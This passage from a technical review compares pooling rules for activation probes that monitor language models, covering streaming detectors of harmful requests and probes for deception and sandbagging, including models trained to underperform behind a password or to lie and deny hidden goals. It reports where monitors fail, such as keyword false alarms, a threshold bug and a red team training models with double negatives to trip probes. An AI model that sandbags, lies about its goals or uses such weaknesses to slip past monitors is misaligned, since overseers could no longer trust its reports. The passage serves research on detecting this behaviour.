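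Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most, to about 1.4%. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones.

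They also tried training on the highest probability so far,

p_t = maxᵤ σ(z̄_u), for u ≤ t,

which matches the alarm rule exactly. It did worse than softmax weighting, and so did a version that moved gradually from p_t = σ(z̄_t) to this maximum during training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the plain maximum suffers from the sparse training signal described earlier. Matching the rule used in deployment is therefore not enough to make a training objective work well.

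### Smoothing in deployment

In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average,

E_t = γ s_t + (1 − γ) E_{t−1},

where s_t is the newest token score. This requires storing one number instead of the last sixteen scores. They did not try the moving average in training.

The rate γ controls a trade-off between noise and speed. If the token noise is independent with standard deviation 1, the noise in the moving average has standard deviation √[γ/(2 − γ)]. The next table applies this to the lie from the first section, which raises the score of each of its tokens by 3, and to a shorter lie of three tokens. The figures in brackets are the peak shift divided by this standard deviation.

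| Smoothing | Noise | Peak shift, ten-token lie | Peak shift, three-token lie | Tokens to reach half of a lasting rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, γ = 0.5 | 0.58 | 3.00 (5.2) | 2.63 (4.5) | 1 |
| Moving average, γ = 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.95 (8.5) | 0.81 (3.5) | 7 |
| Sliding window of 16 | 0.25 | 1.88 (7.5) | 0.56 (2.3) | 8 |

A slow average detects the ten-token lie more reliably, while a fast one detects the three-token lie better and reacts sooner. A threshold chosen for one row would be wrong for the others, so a developer who changes the smoothing between training and use has to choose a new threshold.

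In Anthropic's production system, the probe scores every exchange, and if the score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly 109 of every 110 escalations would have ended without a refusal. The probe's own false-positive rate was therefore far higher than the system's.

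The probe's main benefit was that it reduced compute. An earlier two-stage system, which used a small language model for the first screening, flagged slightly less traffic (0.036%) but needed about eight times as much extra compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system's compute overhead would be about 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. These counts are too small to show that the new system is harder to defeat.

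### Technical terms in harmless conversations

He, Sel and colleagues argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that soft and hard maxima cause the false alarms on technical terms described earlier, because a few such terms can determine the probe's output. In one example, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is a believable name for a fictional disease, and a probe trained with the softmax-weighted loss classifies the question as harmful.

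Their remedy keeps the 16-token windows but replaces the weighted loss with top-k pooling over windows. The training score is the average of the K = 8 highest window scores:

z = (1/K) Σ z̄_t, over the K highest windows.

The ordinary logistic loss then applies to z. The probe achieves a low loss by scoring at least eight windows high in a harmful exchange and keeping even the eight highest scores low in a harmless one. Performance improved as K rose from 4 to 8 but fell at 16. He and colleagues attribute the drop to weak windows diluting the evidence.

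The eight windows can all come from the same part of the text, however, because windows overlap and each token belongs to up to sixteen of them. A single token that scores 32 among tokens that score 0 raises sixteen windows to 2, enough to fill all eight places. Top-k pooling over windows therefore makes an isolated spike less likely to decide the result, but does not rule it out.

The second part of the remedy penalises such spikes directly. With pₜ = σ(z̄_t/2) as a soft measure of which windows look suspicious, the penalty is the weighted variance of the window scores:

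V = Σ pₜ (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ pₜ, with μ = Σ pₜ z̄_t / Σ pₜ.

The complete loss for an exchange with label y is

ℓ(y, z) + 0.01 (1 − y) V.

For the four window scores in the earlier example (−4, −4, −4 and 2), V is about 7.9, which adds 0.08 to the loss. Four equal scores give V = 0, even if all are high, so the penalty discourages only unevenness. The logistic loss has to push the overall level down.

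The factor (1 − y) switches the penalty off for harmful exchanges, where the scores often should be uneven. Most of a harmful exchange may be harmless text, with a dangerous request in one place and further details in another. Forcing the scores to be even then weakens the evidence. Applying the penalty to all examples lowered log-space AUROC in the chemistry tests by 0.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5 on Qwen3-8B and 1.2 on Gemma-2-9B. The Llama drop is well within the variation between runs, but the Qwen3 drop is clear.

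### Where the gain comes from

He et al. report that their method improves the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over the softmax-weighted loss, in biology tests on Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably a gain in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC for the same comparison is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15. Top-k pooling alone reached 78.83, so it accounts for most of the AUROC gain, and the penalty adds the rest.

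The improvement depends heavily on which harmless conversations the test includes. One biology test compares attacks with ordinary chats, and the other compares them with harmless conversations about biology. The table shows log-space AUROC for three streaming rules on both tests. The four figures for biology conversations in the first two rows follow from the averages that He and colleagues report.

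| Training rule | Qwen3: attacks and ordinary chats | Qwen3: biology conversations | Gemma-2: attacks and ordinary chats | Gemma-2: biology conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention windows, then maximum | 93.2 | 17.3 | 97.2 | 49.2 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 86.7 | 35.1 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | 94.1 | 66.9 | 95.2 | 74.0 |

The first row uses the rule that Kramár and colleagues found worked well on long prompts. It separates attacks from ordinary chats as well as the new rule does, but it does much worse when the harmless conversations share vocabulary with the harmful ones. This weakness would not show up if the only harmless examples in the test set were ordinary chats.

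Reliance on keywords may not explain the whole difference. He and colleagues also wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts around 64 alarming biological terms, in settings such as crossword clues and typing corrections. On this test, the new rule beat the softmax-weighted loss by only 1.5 to 2.7 points of ordinary AUROC and came second on both Llama and Qwen3 among the methods tested. Every probe and a fine-tuned language-model classifier did worse here than in the main biology tests, so some of the sensitivity to keywords does not come from pooling.

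Tuning may also favour the new method. He et al. report results on the test sets for different values of K and the penalty's strength, and the values they chose performed best there. For the softmax-weighted loss, they kept the window size and temperature that Cunningham et al. had used on Claude.

Both probes used a moving average in deployment, and the slowest rate that He and colleagues tried, γ = 0.1, worked best for both. Performance fell steadily at higher rates, as the noise calculation above would suggest for evidence that lasts more than a few tokens. An even slower average might have done better.

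### Rules that need the finished text

He and colleagues also compared the streaming rules with the mean, the soft maximum and attention, which all score the complete text. The table shows each rule's log-space AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven chemistry tests and six tests of general high-stakes situations from McKenzie and colleagues.

| Rule | Scores | Chemistry | General high stakes |
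|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Finished text | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Soft maximum | Finished text | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Attention | Finished text | 75.1 | 69.7 |
| Attention windows, then maximum | Text so far | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | Text so far | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | Text so far | 81.7 | 66.5 |

The ranking changes with the task. The two rules that do best on chemistry can run while the model writes, but on general high-stakes texts, all three rules that need the finished text beat all three streaming rules. The same is true of the general tests on Qwen3 and Gemma-2. He et al. state that their method trails the best rule on the general tests by at most 1.4%, but averaging their results for the individual test sets gives a larger gap, with attention ahead of their method by 3.2 points on Llama, 2.4 on Qwen3 and 4.4 on Gemma-2.

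They suggest two reasons. The general texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the exchanges about weapons, so sustained evidence has less room to build up. The definition of "high stakes" is also looser than the expert rules for weapons. The comparison changes length, subject and labelling together, so it cannot show how much each matters. McKenzie and colleagues' own explanation, that the label depends on the whole conversation, would also favour rules that use every token.

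Probes that pool with a mean, a soft maximum or simple attention can all update their scores token by token. But they are trained on complete responses, so their scores on short prefixes can be unreliable. A developer who only wants to find deceptive responses for later review can avoid this problem by waiting until the response is complete. Streaming rules are necessary when the monitor has to act before a user reads the answer or before an agent's next command runs.

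### How soon the alarm comes

A detection rate that counts alarms at any point in a transcript doesn't measure whether they came in time. Alfano and colleagues recorded the timing for 2,828 harmful agent transcripts, using a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in validation. The first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of transcripts, within it in 56% and after it in 28%, and 6% had no alarm. The 94% detection rate therefore includes the 28% in which the first harmful request or action had already passed.

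Some early alarms in harmful transcripts may be false. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in those transcripts, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues read the flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling had missed, so the number of false alarms is unclear.

Labels that mark where harm begins can make alarms come sooner without catching more cases. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) trained a streaming guard with such labels from a teacher model and tested it on 813 unsafe responses. With false alarms allowed on 5% of safe responses, the guard detected 83.6% of the unsafe ones, with a median delay of five tokens. In a single pilot run without the labels, it detected 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens.

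Finer labels can also lead to premature alarms. *NExT-Guard* (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses and found that two guards trained on token labels tended to intervene before that token, possibly because they reacted to keywords. Many test sets would not reveal this problem because, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe responses in existing data turn harmful near the start rather than after a long harmless opening.

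For a lie, the correct moment for an alarm is harder to define. If the model settles on the lie before writing it, an alarm at that point would be correct even though the lie is not yet in the text. Researchers could test for this with pairs of responses, one from an honest model and one from a deceptive model, that begin with the same words. If the scores already differ during the shared opening, the early alarm reflects something in the activations that the words do not show.

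## Deception and sandbagging: results by pooling rule and by tokens scored

Later studies of deception have most often copied a probe that takes a plain average of its token scores, whereas monitors of dangerous requests are mostly designed to detect a passage that stands out. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced this probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Other researchers have since changed its threshold, its training data and the tokens it scores. Their results help show which errors come from pooling and which come from the learned direction w.

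### Apollo's averaged probe

The probe is a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.3-70B. It is trained on true statements, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Every token of the statement except the last five is a separate training example, labeled according to the instruction, so training involves no pooling. The reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses activations after layer 22 of 80 and a strong penalty on large weights.

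In use, the probe scores each token of the model's response, but not the instructions, and takes the mean. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on three kinds of deception: the model hides its own insider trading from its manager, plays characters with a reason to lie, or deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

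The 1% false-positive rate applies only to chat unrelated to deception. An honest report to a manager about a suspicious trade may score much higher than a recipe, so the rate could be well above 1% in situations where deception is possible.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also read through the probe's errors. In some responses the token scores looked sensible, but averaging them misclassified the response. In others the probe gave high scores to text unrelated to deception, or low scores to the lie. Only the first kind of error is clearly a failure of pooling. If it comes from dilution, where a few high scores are averaged with many low ones, taking the maximum instead could correct it, but this would not help with a lie whose tokens all score low.

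### A threshold from tokens for a score from responses

The detection rates also depended on an apparent error in how Apollo's code set the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the probe and could reproduce the published figures only by copying that error. To flag 1% of chat responses, the code should average the scores within each response and take the 99th percentile of those averages. Instead, it took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores from all the responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play responses, down from 96%.

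The direction of this change is surprising. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so a threshold set on token scores would normally be too high for response averages, and correcting it should catch more lies. Differences in response length may explain the result. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 harmless responses have 500 tokens each and an average score near 0, while the other 20 have ten tokens each and average 3. If token scores have a standard deviation of 1, the 99th percentile over all tokens is about 2.3, because the short replies supply only 0.04% of the tokens. But those replies make up 2% of the responses, and nearly all of their averages exceed 2.3, so a threshold that flags 1% of responses has to be about 3. Cooney and colleagues do not say whether this happened with Apollo's data.

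The correction does not change the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

### Mean against maximum on a sandbagging agent

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared the mean and the maximum directly. Bloom and Cooney's *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging* reports tests of Llama-3.3-70B on hacking exercises, in which an agent uses Python and a command line to find a hidden string. When a system prompt told the model to do every task badly, its success rate over 78 exercises fell from 46% to 26%. The researchers counted a transcript as sandbagging if the model failed an exercise with this prompt but solved it without.

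A probe trained in nearly the same way as Apollo's reached an AUROC of 0.97 with mean pooling and 0.99 with max pooling. A language model that read the agent's reasoning, but not the system prompt, reached 0.74. With max pooling and a threshold set on ordinary chat, the probe flagged 88% of the sandbagging transcripts and 2% of the benign ones.

This slightly favours the maximum, which makes sense if a few deliberate mistakes reveal the sandbagging in a long transcript. But only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging, so 88% is 15 of them, and the 0.02 gap between the rules is weak evidence. The probe also fired on some benign transcripts, which Bloom and Cooney describe as a problem for both the mean and the maximum. They propose follow-up questions and attention probes as possible fixes.

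The probe may also have detected the prompt's instruction to do badly rather than the decision to make a particular mistake, because later activations can carry information about that instruction. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the update, and one of the researchers agreed that they had no strong evidence against it.

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) tested the average score over the full response, the peak score and a readout after a follow-up question. It measured how much a black-box monitor, a language model given only the text, improves when it is also given the probe's token scores, and found weak but encouraging gains. Giving the monitor token scores partly avoids the choice of a pooling rule, because the monitor can use the surrounding words to interpret a high score. Since the gains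 were still weak, a better fixed rule may not add much either.

### Scoring a follow-up question instead of the response

A probe can score a model's answer to a question about the suspect response instead of the response itself, as the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Cooney and colleagues built a probe of this kind, called Did-You-Lie. They told models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked each model which countries various cities are in, then asked whether it had lied. The probe trains on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" to the second question.

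They compared it with their version of Apollo's averaged probe on three kinds of lie. In the first, a prompt gives the model a reason to lie about trivia. In the second, a prompt tells Qwen 3.5 27B that it knows the user's gender and must deny knowing it. In the third, the lies come from 13 models that Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned to hide a belief or habit and deny it when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

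| Lies | Averaged response: balanced accuracy | Follow-up answer: balanced accuracy | Averaged response: AUROC | Follow-up answer: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, about trivia | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Prompted, about the user's gender | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Trained into the model | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the models trained to lie, both probes have the same median AUROC, so they rank responses about equally well. The follow-up question's advantage in balanced accuracy must then come mainly from the threshold. Both thresholds came from ordinary chat, and an averaged score can shift when the subject and style of the response change. The follow-up probe always reads a short answer to the same question, so its threshold probably transfers more easily.

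The prompted gender lies show a real difference in ranking, but the two probes also had different training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the scored span alone.

Follow-up questions depend on the model's ability to report on itself. On Llama-3.3-70B, the averaged probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on the trivia lies, compared with 0.74 for the follow-up probe. The gap was even larger on Gemma 4 31B, 0.95 compared with 0.68. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden habits it did not have, and it confessed to them in 17.5 to 20% of cases, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Asking about honesty or truthfulness instead of "did you lie" lowered the median accuracy over all models from 0.82 to 0.79.

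Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the wording of the question matters much more for small models. On SHADE-Arena, the set of agent tasks with a secret goal, rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion or more. On BashArena, another set of agent tasks, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false positives in long episodes. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976.

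The same researchers also tested how many tokens of the follow-up a probe should read. They asked each model exam questions ten times and kept the questions it always answered the same way. They then added a hint that led the model to change its answer, and asked whether it would have given the same answer without help. Probes that read the whole follow-up question and reply did consistently better than probes that read a single token. But when Chinese models gave false answers on politically sensitive subjects, all four probe designs scored above 0.98 on every model except the smallest, and the number of tokens made little difference.

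### The whole response or its last four tokens

When probes score the response itself, their results can change completely depending on which span is scored. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained linear probes on Apollo's role-play responses and tested them on its sandbagging responses, using five models smaller than Llama-3.3-70B. The AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273. The probes had thus learned a signal that carried over to the new data, but it usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones.

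The researcher suspected that differences in response format were affecting the results. The role-play responses are free dialogue, whereas the sandbagging responses contain reasoning and a multiple-choice answer inside tags. Removing the tags made no meaningful difference in early tests. The researcher then replaced each response with a fixed template sentence that stated only the chosen answer. The effect of this template seemed to depend on which tokens the probe averaged.

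To check this, the researcher used one Llama model to choose the last four tokens as the alternative span, then fixed the analysis before running it on another, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each span had its own probe, trained on 287 role-play responses pooled in the same way. The researcher tested the probes on 912 sandbagging and honest responses. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Scored span | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
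|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement raised one AUROC and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval: 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher later found that the code had split some training responses into separate messages. Fixing this changed the difference to 0.395.

Averaging could reverse a ranking even with a single probe, because a small difference over many tokens can outweigh a large one over a few. Suppose the answer takes up the last four tokens of a 104-token response, and a deceptive answer scores 1 point higher per token than an honest one. Suppose also that the 100 tokens of reasoning before the answer score 0.1 points lower per token in the deceptive response, perhaps because of its style. The deceptive response then scores higher over the last four tokens, but its mean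 over the whole response is lower by (10 − 4)/104 ≈ 0.06.

The experiment does not establish that this is what happened, because changing the span also changed the training data for w, so the two rows of the table use different directions. The template also removed both the formatting and the reasoning, and the reasoning was part of the basis for the labels. An identical sentence can't be called deceptive or honest from its wording, so the template scores measure only how well the probe recovers the original label. No combination worked well. The best AUROC was 0.577, and with the template both probes still ranked honest responses higher overall.

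A probe could separate the deceptive responses from the honest ones by the subject of the question, because nearly all the deceptive responses answered questions about dangerous knowledge and nearly all the honest ones answered general exam questions. A score based only on the source of the question would reach an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe that gave dangerous subjects lower scores could fall as low as 0.054 without responding to honesty at all. The template's effect had the same sign within each set of questions, so the subject is unlikely to explain all of it, but one set contained only 21 deceptive responses and the other only 29 honest ones.

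The final test also covered only one small model and one template, though in an early test on Gemma-2-9B the template hardly affected the whole-response score. Apollo's results do not contradict these, because its released settings left the earlier reasoning out of the scored span and its model was more than 20 times as large. Still, anyone who copies the probe and averages every token the assistant wrote may get similarly low AUROCs.

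Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best pooling rule depends on the behaviour and the data. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a larger comparison, found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes.

### Errors that no choice of tokens repairs

Switching among the mean, the maximum, the top-k average and the highest window average cannot fix some failures, because under all four rules, raising one token's score never lowers the response's score. If a deceptive response scores no higher than an honest one of equal length at any position, none of these rules can rank the deceptive response higher. Attention can, because its weights can differ between the two responses, but only if its query distinguishes them.

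*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) changed the reading position and the training data one at a time, so their effects can be separated. Three models answered each of nearly 1,500 factual questions twice, giving true answers as a helpful assistant and false answers as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

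In this first test, the system prompt alone reveals the label. A second test therefore places both answers after the character's prompt. In a third test, the true answer breaks the system prompt's instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, the system prompt requires a number in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer, 13, is in round brackets and the false answer, 11, is in square ones. The next table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, starting with a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

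| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the statement's last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Reads the end-of-turn marker instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Trains on statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Trains on true answers that break instructions, too | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

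Moving the probe by one position, from the last word to the marker that ends the assistant's turn, raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900. The marker is the same token after every answer, so its activation depends less on which word came last. The low score at the last word was mostly due to the probe's position.

In the obedience test, however, the probe stayed far below chance at both positions, because the true statements in its training data were also the ones a well-behaved assistant would make. Reversing the sign of w would help here, but it would lower the score in the first test from 0.900 to 0.100. Only adding training examples in which the true answer disobeys an instruction corrected the direction. The perfect score in the last row is not surprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed those examples to remove this shortcut. The rise from about 0.89 to 0.98 when both answers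 follow the character's prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters.

A version of Apollo's probe trained on instructed statements scored 0.862 in the first test, 0.438 in the second and 0.170 in the third. Pooling can hardly explain the 0.170, since an answer such as "(13)" has too few tokens to dilute the signal much. The training data is a likelier cause, because its deceptive examples follow an instruction to deceive. Apollo's other probe, trained on role-play, did better in all three tests (0.941, 0.819 and 0.393), but it also ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that disobeyed them.

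Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe scored 0.901 in the first test and 0.328 in the second. On Gemma 4 31B, it fell from 1.000 to 0.171. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt on Llama, it reached 0.991. The probe's scores seem to depend on the character's beliefs. By those beliefs, a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was real has lied. Whether this counts as an error depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, because a false answer can harm the user whatever role the model is playing. Under a definition based on the active character's beliefs, the probe would be right. Under either definition, the result has little to do with the number of tokens scored.

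Bloom and Cooney also found that their probes separated honest from sandbagging answers less well on Llama-3.3-70B than on the 8-billion-parameter version, even in multiple-choice tests without written reasoning. Those tests leave so little text to pool that pooling doesn't explain the gap, and Bloom and Cooney concluded that the probes themselves must differ between the models.

### Models trained to sandbag

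Instructions to do badly may leave traces that real sandbagging would not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained the behaviour into models instead. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. The second team used probes like Apollo's, averaged their scores over all tokens, and adjusted each model's scores to a baseline from harmless conversations.

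The averaged probe worked on Cedar, a model that imitated a weaker one on many tests. Cedar scored higher than a benign reference model, and higher than it did when the password was present. The difference remained when the researchers compared only answers that were equally correct, so the probe was not merely detecting mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probe gave higher scores to games that Cedar played well than to games with deliberate blunders. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. In the phase of the game with probes but no retraining, they classified only one of the five models correctly.

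The probe did not work on Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. As a check, the auditors told each model to sandbag and looked at whether its score rose. Oak's did not, so they disregarded its probe. After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty, and these missed Oak as well. All these scores were means, which may have hidden a brief peak. But the new probes gave Oak low scores even on their own validation data, which points to a problem with the probe direction or with what Oak represents. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate a weaker one may underperform by reflex, without any concept of doing so deliberately.

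The team that built the models also attacked the probes by training Oak and a benign model, Baobab, to use double negatives and repeat the options of multiple-choice questions. The probes fired on these passages, and the auditors could see the cause but had no straightforward way to remove it. Dropping repeated options from the scored span would be fairly easy, but double negatives can occur anywhere in the text, and replacing the mean with the maximum would probably make their effect worse.

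A third model, Maple, was benign and looked suspicious only because its baseline was a small set of harmless conversations. Its raised scores disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set, so neither the pooling rule nor the direction caused the error.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models trained to lie, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. For each model, they compared false denials of its hidden goal with honest denials of goals it did not have. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with secret beliefs about the user's gender. These results are encouraging because earlier probes had mostly failed on these models. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the training data, the probe and the scored tokens together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement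 came from pooling.

The exception was a model trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. With the same kind of probe, the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the sandbagging into the conversation before asking the model about it. They argue that without the example the model may not believe it has this goal, in which case its denial is not a lie. Cooney and colleagues had found that the model reasons about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. It may therefore have knowledge of the goal while solving a problem but not when someone asks about its goals in general. This favours monitoring that scores the response to the mathematics question or asks the follow-up immediately after it.

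Hollinsworth and colleagues saw similar behavior in a model they trained to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, about the same as its false-positive rate.

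These cases also make comparisons between pooling rules less conclusive. If a supposed lie is sincere, a rule that correctly leaves it unflagged is scored as missing a lie. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are insufficient on their own. Cooney and colleagues checked the part of Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of model lies, where models under pressure give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge. An automated check disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The check also makes mistakes, but with labels this uncertain, label errors alone could produce a difference of a few hundredths between two pooling rules.

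## How much pooling matters beside training data, seeds and a second check

Like label errors, the training examples, the random weights a probe starts from, and what happens after an alarm can matter as much as the pooling rule. Two large experiments compared pooling with some of these choices. Pooling hardly mattered in one but mattered a great deal in the other.

### What varied among 2,000 deception probes

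Pooling hardly mattered in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, first released in February 2026 as *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. Its probes follow Apollo's method of contrasting an honest instruction with a deceptive one. The researchers varied the wording of the two instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens scored. Of the 57 instruction pairs they prepared, 16 named a specific kind of deception, such as a white lie or forged evidence, 34 rephrased the general contrast, and 7 were controls about harmless behaviour such as joking.

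They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of these settings and tested them on 150 responses from three datasets. An analysis of variance then divided the differences in AUROC among the four factors. If Aᵢ is the AUROC of probe i, Ā the average over all probes and Ā_g the average over the n_g probes that share setting g, a factor's share is

Σ_g n_g (Ā_g − Ā)² / Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)².

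A factor's share is large if the average AUROC changes a lot between its settings. The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Factor | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens scored | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Variance squares the differences, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. On Gemma, changing the instruction pair typically moved the AUROC about 11 times as much as changing the choice of tokens (√(70.6/0.6)). If a new instruction pair typically moved the AUROC by 0.10, a new choice of tokens would move it by about 0.009.

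However, the study tried only five choices of tokens: the first five, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and only the chat-formatting markers. It always averaged them and never tried the maximum, top-k, attention or the standard deviation. The 0.6% therefore measures only the effect of changing which tokens are averaged, not the effect of combining them in a different way.

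A factor's share also depends on how widely the researchers varied it. If the 2,000 probes included the seven control pairs, some probes learned a contrast unrelated to lying, which would increase the instructions' share and reduce the other factors' shares. Averaging over datasets can also hide an effect. If the maximum beat the mean by 0.2 on one dataset and lost by 0.2 on another, its average advantage would be zero, even though the choice mattered greatly on both datasets.

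Another result from the same study is better evidence that pooling was not the main problem. With Apollo's original instructions, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Probes trained directly on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The study describes only mean pooling, so the averaged activations evidently contained enough information to separate the classes, and the first probe had learned the wrong direction. Shortcuts within a dataset, such as the subject of the question, may have raised the higher scores.

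Better instructions recovered part of the difference. The best single pair of instructions raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those pairs by their test results. When they chose the best pair using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

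### Seeds and pooling rules on Gemini prompts

Pooling mattered much more in the tests by Kramár and colleagues on users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe from 100 random seeds, which set its starting weights, and kept the seed with the lowest loss on validation data. This lowered the test loss, which is the weighted error described earlier written as a fraction, by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. They report that the test loss ranged from 0.025 to 0.064 across designs. The 0.025 appears to come from a selected seed, since the lowest median in their detailed results is 0.027, but this barely changes the comparison.

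The average gain of 0.008 came mostly from two probes that take a maximum per head. The table shows one of them beside three other probes. The last column gives the lowest test loss among the 100 seeds, and finding it requires the test labels.

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
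| Attention windows | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Maximum per head | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |

The attention-window probe beat the attention probe at the median seed, but the attention probe's best seed beat every seed of the attention-window probe. Training each probe only once could therefore have reversed their ranking by chance.

The attention and window probes use the same kind of network and the same number of heads, so the difference in their results is mostly due to pooling. Most of that difference comes from very long prompts, where the attention probe missed most of the attacks and the window probe missed very few. Neither was consistently better on the other eight test sets. The mean-pooled probe's higher loss has more than one cause, since that probe also did badly on jailbreaks, which are short, and has no neural network before the pooling step.

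The effect of pooling almost disappeared in the same team's tests on public datasets, where the training and test data came from the same source. On nine of those datasets, all the pooling rules that shared the same network had a median AUROC between 0.970 and 0.983. Picking the best of 100 seeds raised the AUROC by 0.011 on average, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst of these pooling rules.

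The two experiments don't conflict, because the deception study compared different kinds of averages on conversational answers, while the Gemini study compared very different pooling rules on prompts that were often hundreds of times longer than the training examples.

### Repairing a probe with better examples

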